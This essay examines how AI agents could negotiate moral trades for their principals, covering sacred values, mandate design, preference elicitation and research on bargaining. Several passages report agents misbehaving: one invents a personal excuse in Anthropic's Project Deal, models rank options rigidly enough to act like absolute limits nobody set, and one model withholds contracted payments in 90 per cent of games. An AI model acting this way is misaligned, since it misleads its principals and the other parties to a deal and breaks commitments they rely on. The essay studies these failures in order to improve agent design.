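Tenbrunsel and colleagues wanted to know whether people stand on principle only when they have a good alternative to a deal. They paired 212 business students, with one student in each pair representing a logging company and the other a Native American tribe that considered four groves of trees sacred. The pairs negotiated over how many groves the company could fell, how it would fell them, and how many educational facilities it would pay for. Beforehand, half the students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while the rest wrote about how they would approach the talks. If a pair failed to agree, the dispute would go to court, where each side believed it had either a 25 per cent or a 75 per cent chance of losing.

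When both sides thought they had a good chance in court, 21 per cent of the pairs who had written about principles failed to agree, compared with 4 per cent of the other pairs. When both expected to lose, the figures were 0 and 8 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each group had only about 26 pairs, so the first result reflects about four extra failures. Tenbrunsel and colleagues conclude that some issues are "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people treat them as sacred until they have to trade them.

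The experiment gives that conclusion only limited support, because the students' instructions allowed them to trade away the groves they were passionate about. On the score sheets, the tribe lost 800 points if a grove was clear-cut and gained 800 points from two educational facilities.

A weak outside option can also lead people to compromise in order to protect what they hold sacred. If the tribe had a 75 per cent chance of losing all four groves in court, it would lose three on average, so a deal that gave up two would save one. If the chance were 25 per cent, it would lose only one on average, and the same deal would sacrifice an extra grove. Someone who cared only about how many groves survived would accept the deal in the first case and refuse it in the second, while someone who thought it always wrong to consent to felling would refuse it in both.

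### Prohibitions, preferences and poses

A negotiator who hears "that is not negotiable" has to work out what it means. The speaker may have a prohibition that no benefit could override, or a strong preference that a very good offer would outweigh. They may also be bluffing to get better terms, perhaps even by feigning a moral objection.

An AI agent can reasonably start by asking its principal directly whether any benefit could be great enough to justify a trade. When Ginges and colleagues asked people this question, those who said yes and those who said no later reacted to money in opposite ways. But people can call a value absolute without having thought much about it. Tenbrunsel and colleagues describe experiments by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner, who found that people became more willing to make such trade-offs after trying to think of cases where the benefits would outweigh the costs.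 Participants also found genetically engineered wheat more acceptable when the chance of harm was 1 in 100,000 than when it was 1 in 10. An agent could put cases like these to its principal before negotiations start. It should not pressure the principal into giving in, because some people will abandon a sincere commitment in an interview and regret it afterwards.

Finding out what the other side means is harder. Someone who just has a strong preference or is bluffing should soften as the offer improves, but a better offer insults someone who really holds the value sacred. A simple negotiating program that improves its offer a little each round could repeat that insult until the deadline. An apology or another symbolic gesture is a safer test, because it should mean little to someone who only wants more money.

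People's past conduct is better evidence than their words of whether they will trade a value, especially if they gave up a lot by refusing. Atran and Axelrod mention the Lakota Sioux, who have rejected hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation for the Black Hills despite their poverty. Atran and Axelrod point out that a sceptic can explain any refusal afterwards, including this one, as holding out for more, but that the explanation does not help to predict the next refusal.

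### Prohibitions in an agent's mandate

A principal's instructions to an agent can include prohibitions, which rule out options, and preferences, which change how much weight the agent gives each option. If the principal is only pretending that an issue is non-negotiable, the agent should not treat that claim as either one. The principal should tell the agent what the issue is really worth to them and decide separately what the agent may say about it.

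Software that scores deals can treat a prohibition like any other term if the prohibition is written as a very large penalty, but a large enough gain can then outweigh the penalty. Suppose Vera thinks eating meat is always wrong. Her mandate gives 6 points for each person who stops eating meat for a year and deducts 100 points if she eats a steak. Some of Paul's friends would enjoy watching her eat one and offer to become vegetarians for a year if she does. If 17 friends make the offer, the deal scores 2 points, and the software would accept it even though Vera thinks eating the steak is wrong.

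| Deal | Score with a 100-point penalty | Score with a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Paul gives up meat, Vera donates 1 per cent | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 |
| Paul gives up meat, Vera eats a steak | 6 − 100 = −94 | Excluded |
| Ten people give up meat, Vera eats a steak | 60 − 100 = −40 | Excluded |
| Twenty people give up meat, Vera eats a steak | 120 − 100 = 20 | Excluded |

With the penalty, the agent picks the last deal and commits Vera to the steak, whereas with the prohibition it picks the first. A penalty of 1,000 would only raise the number of people needed for such a deal to 168, and an agent that could search among millions of strangers might find that many. Enough money would also outweigh the penalty if the mandate gave points for it.

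Very large penalties also make an agent too cautious about accidents. Suppose the first deal includes regular restaurant meals with Paul, which carry a 1 per cent chance that a kitchen will serve Vera meat by mistake. At a penalty of 1,000 points, that risk subtracts 10 points, so the agent rejects a deal otherwise worth 3. A prohibition that covers every possible accident would be even worse. Prohibiting specific acts is better, for instance by telling the agent never to agree to anything that requires Vera to knowingly eat meat. The tribe's representative would likewise have to choose between an instruction never to consent to felling and one to save as many trees as possible.

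Point scores also fail to capture the absolutists' reactions to money. If every item in a deal adds a fixed number of points, adding something desirable can never make the deal worse, yet adding money made it worse for the absolutists. The mandate may therefore need to specify which things the agent can exchange for which. Vera might happily accept money for a day's work but want her agent to reject any offer of money for eating meat, without passing it on to her or asking for more.

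### Deals that leave the value intact

Negotiators can sometimes reach agreement by changing what they ask of the other side. In 1951, Israel was desperately short of money but refused to discuss German compensation for the property of murdered Jews until Germany publicly expressed contrition. Without that, payment would have looked like an attempt to buy forgiveness. The text of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's speech to parliament took serious negotiation, and Atran and Axelrod call the result half-hearted because he said that most Germans had abhorred the crimes and taken no part in them. The speech was still enough to open the way to reparations.

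An apology that seems insincere can do more harm than no apology. When Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, apologised for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, he blamed a few wayward soldiers, and many people in the Arab and Muslim world angrily dismissed the apology. An AI agent could suggest an apology, find out privately whether it would help, and work on the wording. But the principal still has to mean it, and the other side may doubt the principal's sincerity if they know an AI wrote the apology.

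People who would refuse money for a moral good will sometimes exchange it for another moral good. This is encouraging for moral trade, since Paul offers Vera fewer suffering animals and she offers him help for the poor. But in the symbolic concessions that calmed absolutists, opponents gave up something they themselves held sacred, while Paul gives up meat, which he eats mostly for convenience. Ginges and colleagues didn't test a concession like his, so it is unknown whether it would satisfy someone who considers animal life sacred.

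The parties can also agree on conduct without changing their principles. The founder of Hamas, Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, offered Israel a ten-year truce in return for complete withdrawal from the territories captured in 1967 and a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza. He said at various times that the truce could be renewed for decades, but that it would never mean recognising Israel. A Hamas adviser compared this to the Irish Republican Army's willingness to accept a permanent armistice while refusing to recognise British sovereignty over Northern Ireland. Many Israelis suspected that Hamas would use the time to prepare for war. Such a deal doesn't remove either side's reasons for breaking it, so it needs more factual trust, or better monitoring, than a deal between parties who have come to agree on principles.

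Vague wording can help too. In the Second World War, the United States promised to accept only Japan's unconditional surrender, but the Japanese insisted on preserving their emperor. The Americans made clear that he could keep his title and liberty, and went on calling the surrender unconditional. An AI agent that insisted on defining every term might prevent a deal like this. But Vera and Paul would be unwise to leave it unclear whether a vegetarian may eat fish.

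Practical agreements may be possible even where many people hold sacred values. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* used representative samples of Israelis and Palestinians to estimate how each group valued 256 possible deals. Both groups valued 55 of them above the status quo. Deals with freedom of movement, access to holy sites for everyone, prisoner releases and recognition of Israel as the Jewish nation state generally did better than deals for an independent Palestinian state with territorial gains. But a group can favour a deal overall while some of its members consider part of it forbidden. An agent negotiating for a group would have to know about those members, and the group's average valuation would not reveal them.

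### AI agents and sacred issues

In *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations*, a master's thesis at MIT, Chen (2025) asked whether language models could handle sacred values alongside ordinary, "mundane" interests. Chen drew on a collection of prompts that people had tested in simulated two-party negotiations, counted the outcomes, and assessed the exchanges for qualities drawn from Kantian ethics, such as transparency and consent. The models traded mundane interests very well but struggled with beliefs and values, where they tended to oversimplify moral reasoning or obscure cultural considerations.

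Chen recommends that a human check the agent's work and that developers add technical safeguards for important values. The simulations tested the prompts, but in the summary Chen mentions no test of these recommendations and no test with people whose own sacred values were at stake. Models have improved a lot since the thesis appeared in May 2025, so today's agents may reason about values less crudely. They would still need to learn from their principals which values are sacred, and human checks take time. If Vera had to review every proposal that involved animals, her agent would save her little work, since she uses it mainly to negotiate about animals. She could instead approve a list of prohibited acts at the start and review only the final deal.

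## Turning a person's values into an agent's instructions

Vera's agent can use a list of prohibited acts to rule out deals, but not to choose among the rest. To choose, it needs something like the figures in the earlier example, where Paul's diet was worth 6 to Vera and each 1 per cent of her income that she gave up counted as a loss of 3. Hardly anyone could state such figures, so the agent has to work them out by talking to her, and it can lose information at every step.

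The agent starts by interviewing Vera, but the interview covers only what one of them thinks to bring up. Vera may never say whether she would rather Paul gave up chicken or beef, though a year of chicken dinners kills far more animals than a year of beef. The agent then infers her priorities from her answers. "I care a lot about animals and somewhat about poverty" could mean that she gives animals twice as much weight as poverty or twenty times as much, and she would accept very different trades in the two cases. Next, the agent writes these priorities into a mandate, which leaves out her hesitations and most of her reasons. Finally, it ranks the deals on offer, including some that did not come up in the interview. If Paul proposes to eat meat only at weekends and the mandate mentions only full vegetarianism, the agent has to guess how much Vera would value his offer.

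### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic went through all these steps with real people and their belongings in Project Deal. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees in the San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, what prices they had in mind and how their agents should behave. Each interview took less than ten minutes. Anthropic used each person's answers to write their agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work. Everyone had $100 to spend, which the company paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

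The agents haggled on the messaging platform Slack, and nobody could intervene once trading began. They negotiated and closed deals without consulting their principals or getting their approval, which Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment. The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a less powerful model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants did not learn which until they had completed a survey.

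In the real market, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods, and 46 per cent said they would pay for a service like this.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. Across the 782 sales in all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, which are large differences given a median price of $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Most people represented by Haiku did not seem to notice the disadvantage, and people rated Haiku's deals as fair as Opus's. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the goods and prices that Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's,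 a split that could easily be due to chance.

Instructions about how to bargain had little measurable effect. One employee wanted to seem nice and "not a haggler", while another told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Items from sellers who wanted an aggressive agent sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the remaining difference was not statistically significant, and buyers who wanted an aggressive agent paid no less than others. The agents could follow instructions on style, and one spent the week talking like an exasperated cowboy because its principal had asked it to. A principal's asking price seems to have mattered more than the tone they wanted, which suggests that Vera should spend her ten minutes deciding the largest donation she would make rather than how the agent should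 talk.

The short interviews also missed some basic facts. One man's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned. It had picked up his taste well, but not how much he wanted a second one. An agent arranging moral trades could easily make the same mistake, since a donor who cares deeply about malaria may feel that she already gives enough to fight it. The agents also made things up. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had replied slowly because it had been busy moving into a new place. That did no harm, but a made-up detail about Paul's diet could lead Vera into a bad deal.

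### Project Swap and the 61 per cent

In a second experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how much an agent learns from a short conversation. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then negotiated swaps on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books, and the agents ranked the same ten for them. On average, an agent put 61 per cent of the pairs, or about 27 of 45, in the same order as the person it represented. Random guessing would match 22 or 23 on average.

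The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their principals. When Anthropic reran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. But even a better negotiator can't know that its principal no longer likes detective novels if the subject never came up.

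A swap pleases both sides only if both agents are right. Suppose one agent thinks Vera would prefer Paul's book to her own, and another thinks Paul would prefer Vera's. If each has a 61 per cent chance of being right, independently of the other, both are right only about 37 per cent of the time.

| Result of the swap | Agents 61 per cent accurate | Agents guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the book they receive | 0.61 × 0.61 = 37% | 25% |
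| Only one does | 2 × 0.61 × 0.39 = 48% | 50% |
| Neither does | 0.39 × 0.39 = 15% | 25% |

This is only an illustration, because the agents' errors may not be independent. If the two agents were always right or wrong together, the first figure would be 61 per cent. If their errors coincided as rarely as possible, it would be 22 per cent. Agents built on the same model may well make some of the same errors.

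Every mistake also counts equally in the 61 per cent, whether an agent confuses two books its principal likes about equally or confuses her favourite with one she would never open. Suppose half the pairs are near-ties, on which the agents can only guess. To average 61 per cent, they must then be right on 72 per cent of the other pairs, and when both principals have clear preferences, both agents are right 52 per cent of the time. Swaps that go wrong over a near-tie also do little harm. But agents pick the best-looking deal they can find, and a deal often looks best because the agent has overestimated its value.

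### Why moral priorities are harder to learn

Many people have not decided how important helping animals is compared with reducing poverty. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe people as judging by several priorities at once, each with its own authority. For example, someone may want both to save as many lives as possible and to protect their own family. Asked whether they would save their mother or 1,000 strangers, they may have no considered answer, and may pick one arbitrarily if an interviewer insists. An agent would then record a firm preference that the person it represents does not have.

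Such conflicts are common on other subjects too. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears for the technology. Hope and alarm mostly coexisted within the same person. A lawyer in Israel saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read without it. The participants already used AI and had agreed to talk about it, but their answers suggest that an interviewer can bring out mixed feelings by asking open questions. A mandate that gave the lawyer a single score for "supports AI" would leave out those mixed feelings.

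Answers also depend on how the question is presented. Vera may refuse to give up 1 per cent of her income to get Paul to stop eating meat, but also feel bad about letting him continue so that she can keep the money. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of language models' preferences, allows for this by putting the options in different orders and recording how often the model picks each. An agent could do the same with its principal, though few people would be willing to answer ten versions of one question.

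People's stated values can also differ from the ones they act on. A donor who calls global poverty the great moral issue of our time but gives $100 a year leaves her agent with conflicting evidence of how much she cares about it. She may want the agent to help her live up to her words, or she may have been describing the person she would like to be. An agent should not treat hypothetical answers, like those in Pelc's surveys, as firm offers.

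One way to handle indecision is to exclude it. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares the stated and revealed preferences of language models, let the models answer "equal" or "depends" to a dilemma, then excluded those answers from the preference rankings and reported them separately. This makes sense for isolating clear choices. But if Vera's agent did the same, its mandate would be based only on the questions she found easy, and the difficult ones are likely to come up in a moral trade.

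### What fills the gaps in a mandate

When the mandate doesn't cover something, the model falls back on what it learned in training. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) compared those defaults with people's judgments. They asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using scenarios that other researchers had already put to people.

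When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90 per cent of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models tended to choose as most people did, preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They did worse on family, where Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants, the opposite of most people's choice. In five of fourteen cases, it also changed its preferred patient when the researchers described the two in the other order.

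The models differed most from people when weighing one consideration against another. In comparisons that 289 people had answered, people generally put age before drinking, while many models put drinking first. People might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a serious illness, but two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient whatever else was true. In cases designed to divide opinion, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

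Such rigid rankings would be a serious fault in a negotiator. An agent that always lets one issue decide will treat a preference on that issue as an absolute limit, without being asked to, and will refuse to concede even a little on it for a large gain on another.

Dickerson and colleagues also tested whether examples could make up for the defaults. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers showed a model 20 of one person's choices and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. Four of the eight models they tested did slightly worse with the examples than without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with examples, scoring 64 per cent, up from 58 per cent without them. A small neural network trained on the same 20 choices predicted 82 per cent of the rest correctly, and a simple decision tree predicted 77 per cent, so the choices contained information that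 the language models had failed to use.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may learn better from examples, but it is less certain that their defaults have moved closer to people's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared a wide range of models with a representative sample of people, using a theory that traces moral judgments to a few basic concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty. More capable models differed more from the human sample. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), 25 participants and ten models judged which of two people was morally better, based on what each had done. When one had done something very good and something slightly bad, and the other had done two fairly good things, participants agreed with the models about as often as they would have by chance. The sample is small, but an agent has to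 make the same kind of judgment whenever a deal has both good and bad parts.

Shared defaults could also hide possible trades. If the agents for Vera and Paul run on the same model and neither mandate is detailed, both agents may fill the gaps with the same moderate concern for animals and for the poor. The two principals would then appear to want much the same things, and their agents would find little to trade.

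### Getting a better mandate

Pairwise choices are the most common way to learn priorities. The agent asks its principal to choose between two options in each of many pairs, then fits a model such as Bradley–Terry to the answers. The model gives each option a score, and the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring option. The kidney data suggest that a simple statistical model can learn a good deal from 20 such answers. By the same calculation as for the books, two agents that were each 82 per cent accurate would both be right about two thirds of the time. But those patients differed in only three ways, all known in advance, which is rarely true of the options in a moral trade.

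Forced choices also fail to distinguish being torn from being indifferent. Someone may choose either option when deciding whether to save their mother or 1,000 strangers, or whether a trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Both pairs then look like ties, although an agent can safely concede an issue its principal does not care about and should not concede one she agonises over. Flanigan and Si therefore recommend letting people report that they are undecided. In their simulations, this also considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn preferences accurately.

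Some priorities do not show up in single comparisons. Vera might want to divide her giving evenly between health and education, so her opinion of one deal depends on what her other deals support. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of individual cases can miss such priorities completely, however many questions the agent asks. They suggest asking people directly about their priorities, then using the answers to interpret their choices. The interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) followed a similar order. Participants first explained which facts about a patient should and should not count. The interviewer then took two facts that a participant considered relevant, described a hard choice in which each fact favoured a different patient, and asked the participant to choose and explain why.

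An agent could try to save time by asking only the questions it expects to learn most from, a method called active learning. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, argue that this method relies on assumptions about preferences that moral judgments may not meet. In some of their simulations, it did as poorly as asking questions at random, or worse. Researchers also need to test interviewers on suitable people. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) explored using models as stand-ins for participants, with instructions such as "You subscribe to a Kantian code of ethics." Real principals seldom have values that fit into one sentence, so success with such a stand-in would not show that an interviewer could handle someone who is unsure.

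An agent that records how unsure it is can ask the person it represents questions during the negotiation. Suppose Vera's agent thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Paul's diet is worth 6 to her and a 30 per cent chance that it is worth only 1. She still values each 1 per cent of her income at 3.

| Donation Paul asks for | Vera's gain if his diet is worth 6 | Vera's gain if it is worth 1 | Expected gain if the agent accepts at once | Expected gain if it asks her first |
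|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 5.25 | 0.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 1% | 3 | −2 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | −3.5 | 0 | 1.05 |

The agent has no reason to ask Vera about the smallest donation, because she gains either way. Asking is worth 0.6 to her at 1 per cent and 1.05 at 1.5 per cent, so if she loses 0.7 in time and annoyance from each interruption, the agent should ask only about the largest. By then it can show her a concrete offer, which is easier to judge than an abstract question about animals and poverty.

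This works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and the kidney study gives some reason to doubt that it can. When Dickerson and colleagues let the models toss a coin instead of choosing a patient, the models did so far less often than people did. Further training on people's decisions made four smaller models toss the coin more often, but more than 60 per cent of their tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to toss it in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had been undecided. An agent like that would often ask Vera about things she had already settled and make decisions for her where she was undecided.

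The last safeguard is ratification, in which the principal gets enough information to judge a deal by her own values before approving it. This would have stopped the snowboard deal. But people may approve whatever their agent suggests. In the randomised trial in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical analysis with an AI coding agent that favoured one of the reasonable options, chosen at random. They went with that option 86 per cent of the time. The analysts were experts working in their own field, so Vera may be even easier to sway.

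Her agent could ask for her limit before showing her the offer, and explain the reasons to refuse as fully as the reasons to accept. But she would still see only the deals it brought her. If it had misjudged her priorities and rejected a better offer earlier, she would have no way of knowing.

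## How well AI agents find joint gains in bargaining

Even with an accurate mandate and a willing partner, Vera's agent has to find a trade. It must work out what Paul cares about, put together packages that might suit them both, exchange concessions with his agent, and recognise whether an offer is better for her than no deal. An agent may do some of these tasks well and others badly, so the final deal alone does not show where it went wrong.

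Researchers usually study how well AI agents find joint gains by assigning payoffs to each side and comparing the result with the best deal available. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) recount in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* that in early tests, from 2024, models often accepted offers plainly worse than an alternative and failed to stick to their goals. On NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform for trading and price games, models negotiated in much the same way whatever the situation.

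Newer models reach agreement easily. In the 160 commercial tasks of *From Chats to Markets*, even the worst model ran out of time in only 8.2 per cent of negotiations. *PieArena* (2026), which uses business school negotiation cases, reports that the best agents perform at the level of MBA students. But two agents can agree quickly and still miss a deal both sides would have preferred.

### Bargaining over the ten terms of a car sale

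In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether agents know what the other side wants and whether they use that knowledge. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery date, down payment, trade-in allowance, model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories. Each trial used new random weights for how much each side cared about each term, and neither agent saw the other side's weights. Each side's score ranged from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for its ideal contract.

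In some conditions, one or both agents also received a list that sorted the other side's preferences into critical, important and flexible. The list came with advice, such as demanding something in return for whatever the other side badly needed. The main experiment ran 100 trials per condition, all with Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B.

| Who had the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Total | No deal |
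|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Giving both sides the lists raised the total by less than 5 per cent. When only the seller had a list, the buyer did better, the seller did worse, and more negotiations failed. If these averages leave out failed negotiations, as those in a follow-up experiment did, giving only the seller a list may have lowered the total. It falls from about 0.95 with no lists to 0.87 when each failure is counted as zero for both sides.

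The models had understood the lists. Cosentino and colleagues examined the reasoning that the model wrote before each message, and counted a preference it attributed to the other side as correct if it was among that side's five strongest and pointed in the right direction. Halfway through a negotiation, more than 70 per cent of the informed buyers' attributions were correct. Before making any offer, one buyer's agent had noted that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and cared little about the trade-in allowance. Agents without a list had to infer the other side's preferences from the conversation, and were less accurate but better than chance.

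The agents then got little in return for their concessions. Cosentino and colleagues checked every offer that moved towards the other side's presumed wishes, and found that the agent's own top priorities typically gained nothing or got slightly worse. When only one agent had a list, that agent tended to get the least in return.

When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preference in 63 to 91 per cent of cases. A seller that gave way on the model or interior should have asked for more money in return, but the average final price was within $1,000 of the average when the buyer gave way. The first price that either agent proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price.

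In the follow-up experiment, agents had to plan a trade before each offer by naming a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package that linked the two. Among agents with lists, the average distance from the nearest efficient deal was 0.053 without this plan and 0.058 with it, a negligible difference, while the share of failed negotiations rose from 13 to 20 per cent. In one exchange where the plans clashed, a buyer offered a 15 per cent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller answered by offering accessories if the allowance went back down to $5,000. Each proposal made sense on its own, but the seller's cancelled the increase the buyer had asked for.

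DeepSeek-R1 produced similar results. The total rose from 1.051 to 1.120 when both sides had lists. Giving only the seller a list again helped the buyer, and the plan did not clearly improve efficiency. With this model, though, buyers were accommodating too.

Cosentino and colleagues mainly ask whether an agent can turn information to its own advantage. Vera and Paul would care more about whether information helps them both, and here the results are better. Giving agents the lists without the forced plan reduced the distance to the nearest efficient deal from 0.084 to 0.053. The instructions may also have made the agents too generous, since every agent read that making a deal was important and that it should not let the perfect be the enemy of the good. Both models are well behind current ones, some of which do far better on a simpler swap.

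### Putting together a good package

In *From Chats to Markets*, agents negotiated price and other terms, such as lease length or delivery speed. A higher price only moves money from one side to the other, so the agents could create value only through the other terms. Depending on the model, the average deal captured 57 to 67 per cent of the maximum total gain.

The efficient deals were often lopsided. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the Pareto frontier more often than any other model, but only 8.5 per cent of its deals were both efficient and fair. No model exceeded 8.9 per cent, even though an efficient deal could count as fair with a split as uneven as 72 to 28.

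Thinking about the other side helped agents in these tasks. Before each message, an agent wrote a private estimate of its opponent's limits and tactics. When the researchers removed this step from agents running on Qwen3-VL-32B, the average score for deal quality fell from 30.9 to 27.4 out of 100 in negotiations between one buyer and one seller, and from 23.2 to 17.5 in larger markets. An agent looking for Vera's best partner among many strangers would be in a larger market.

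*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports much better results from 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. A buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. In the main tests, the nine models captured 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible profit, and the strongest model from each of three companies averaged 98.9 per cent.

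The task probably explains most of the difference. The agents had to get only the quantity right, because the payment cancels out when the two profits are added, and their instructions included the profit formulas. The agents in *From Chats to Markets* had to discover which of several terms mattered more to the other side. Moral trades are more like the second task, since Vera's agent does not start with a formula for what Paul wants.

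Liang and Xu also compared the models with a theoretical equilibrium in which each side does as well as it can given what it has learned from the offers so far. In theory, the parties should settle after 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98. When later agreements are counted as worth less, the models kept 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 per cent in theory. But a round between AI agents lasts seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest and found better deals, so the extra rounds may be worthwhile.

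Agents that negotiate in ordinary language can also propose terms that depend on future events. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with catering contracts, in which ingredients might spoil, deliveries might go missing and prices might change. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves. Without this uncertainty, the models agreed on nearly efficient contracts. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average, and a simple program that gradually lowered its demands did better.

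Unless the researchers prompted them, the agents rarely protected themselves against the uncertainty by adding clauses such as one that carries a missed delivery over to the next week. With prompting, they added more of these clauses, but the contracts were hardly any easier to fulfil. Vera's agent may therefore need to be told to plan for her losing her job or Paul falling ill, and somebody should check that the clause it writes would help.

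### Conceding and holding out

Once the agents have some possible packages, they have to decide how quickly to make concessions. Bergemann and colleagues studied this in a tournament where five models from 2025 haggled over the prices of 600 products. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. A Yale University announcement about 15,000 simulated negotiations appears to refer to this tournament, though Newsroom America's summary of the announcement, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), doesn't name the models.

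OpenAI's o3 did best, capturing 77 per cent of the available gains as a seller and 47.2 per cent as a buyer, and closing at least 95 per cent of possible deals in both roles. As a seller, it opened at about three times the lowest price it could accept, while the others opened at around twice theirs, and it then conceded faster than they did. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, but it captured only 24.3 per cent of the gains and completed the fewest deals.

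Price was the only term, so the tournament shows who wins a larger share of a fixed gain, not who finds a logroll. A high opening demand may be less useful in a moral trade. In the car negotiations, the first price strongly influenced the final one whatever the two sides' priorities were. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four models with human negotiators and found that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models opened near the extremes of the acceptable range regardless of how strong their position was.

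When more than two agents bargain, they can hold out so long that they lose a deal they would all have accepted. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the same five agents met repeatedly, and one had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. The other four had enough votes to pass a deal, and every game contained at least one deal that was better for all four than their outside options. Yet agents told to bargain hard rejected between 72 and 81 per cent of the proposals that were better for them than their outside option, depending on the model.

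By the fifth game, the agents gave the saboteur the lowest trust score in at least 82.5 per cent of their assessments in the main setting. The scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. When the researchers added instructions on how to use trust in proposals and votes, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast agreed up to 23 percentage points more often than agents without trust scores. The instructions made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its trust scores were more accurate. As in the car sale, agents did not always act on useful information about the other side.

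### Recognising a bad deal

An agent should never accept a deal that is worse for its principal than no deal. Liang and Xu found that 19.2 per cent of the contracts made by the weakest models they tested lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the strongest models.

Pressure from a strong opponent can cause the same mistake. In a third of the cases in the Yale tournament, the buyer's limit was below the seller's, so the agents should have walked away. When GPT-4.1 was selling to o3, it still accepted a loss in 11.5 per cent of these cases. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900.

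Software can prevent errors like these by comparing each offer with a fixed limit before the agent accepts it. This check is harder when a contract's value depends on later events. In a study by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues that used recent models, 15.1 per cent of the contracts still left at least one side worse off than no contract. Agents also turned down better offers than the ones they later accepted. Comparing offers with a fixed limit would not catch that mistake, so an agent should also keep a record of earlier offers and try to reopen the best one before accepting a worse one.

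The two sides also have to carry out the contract. In a separate test, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues gave models ready-made contracts and told them to maximise their own payoff. When GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer against a supplier that kept its word, it broke the contract in 90 per cent of games, usually by withholding the last payment after the goods had arrived. Other models broke it less often. Telling the models not to break the contract first, or reminding them that the parties would deal with each other again, greatly reduced the breaches. Vera would be wise to include such an instruction if her agent controls her monthly donation, because Paul's factual trust in her depends on it.

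### When revealing priorities helps

Each agent in a moral trade has to decide how much to reveal about its principal. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of sharing such information with ten models. In the trading game, two agents each held a stock of two resources and could see each other's stocks. The researchers told each agent its own exact values and varied what it knew about the other side's values: nothing, which resource the other side preferred, or exactly how much the other side valued each unit.

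| Model | Share of possible total gain with rankings | Share with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
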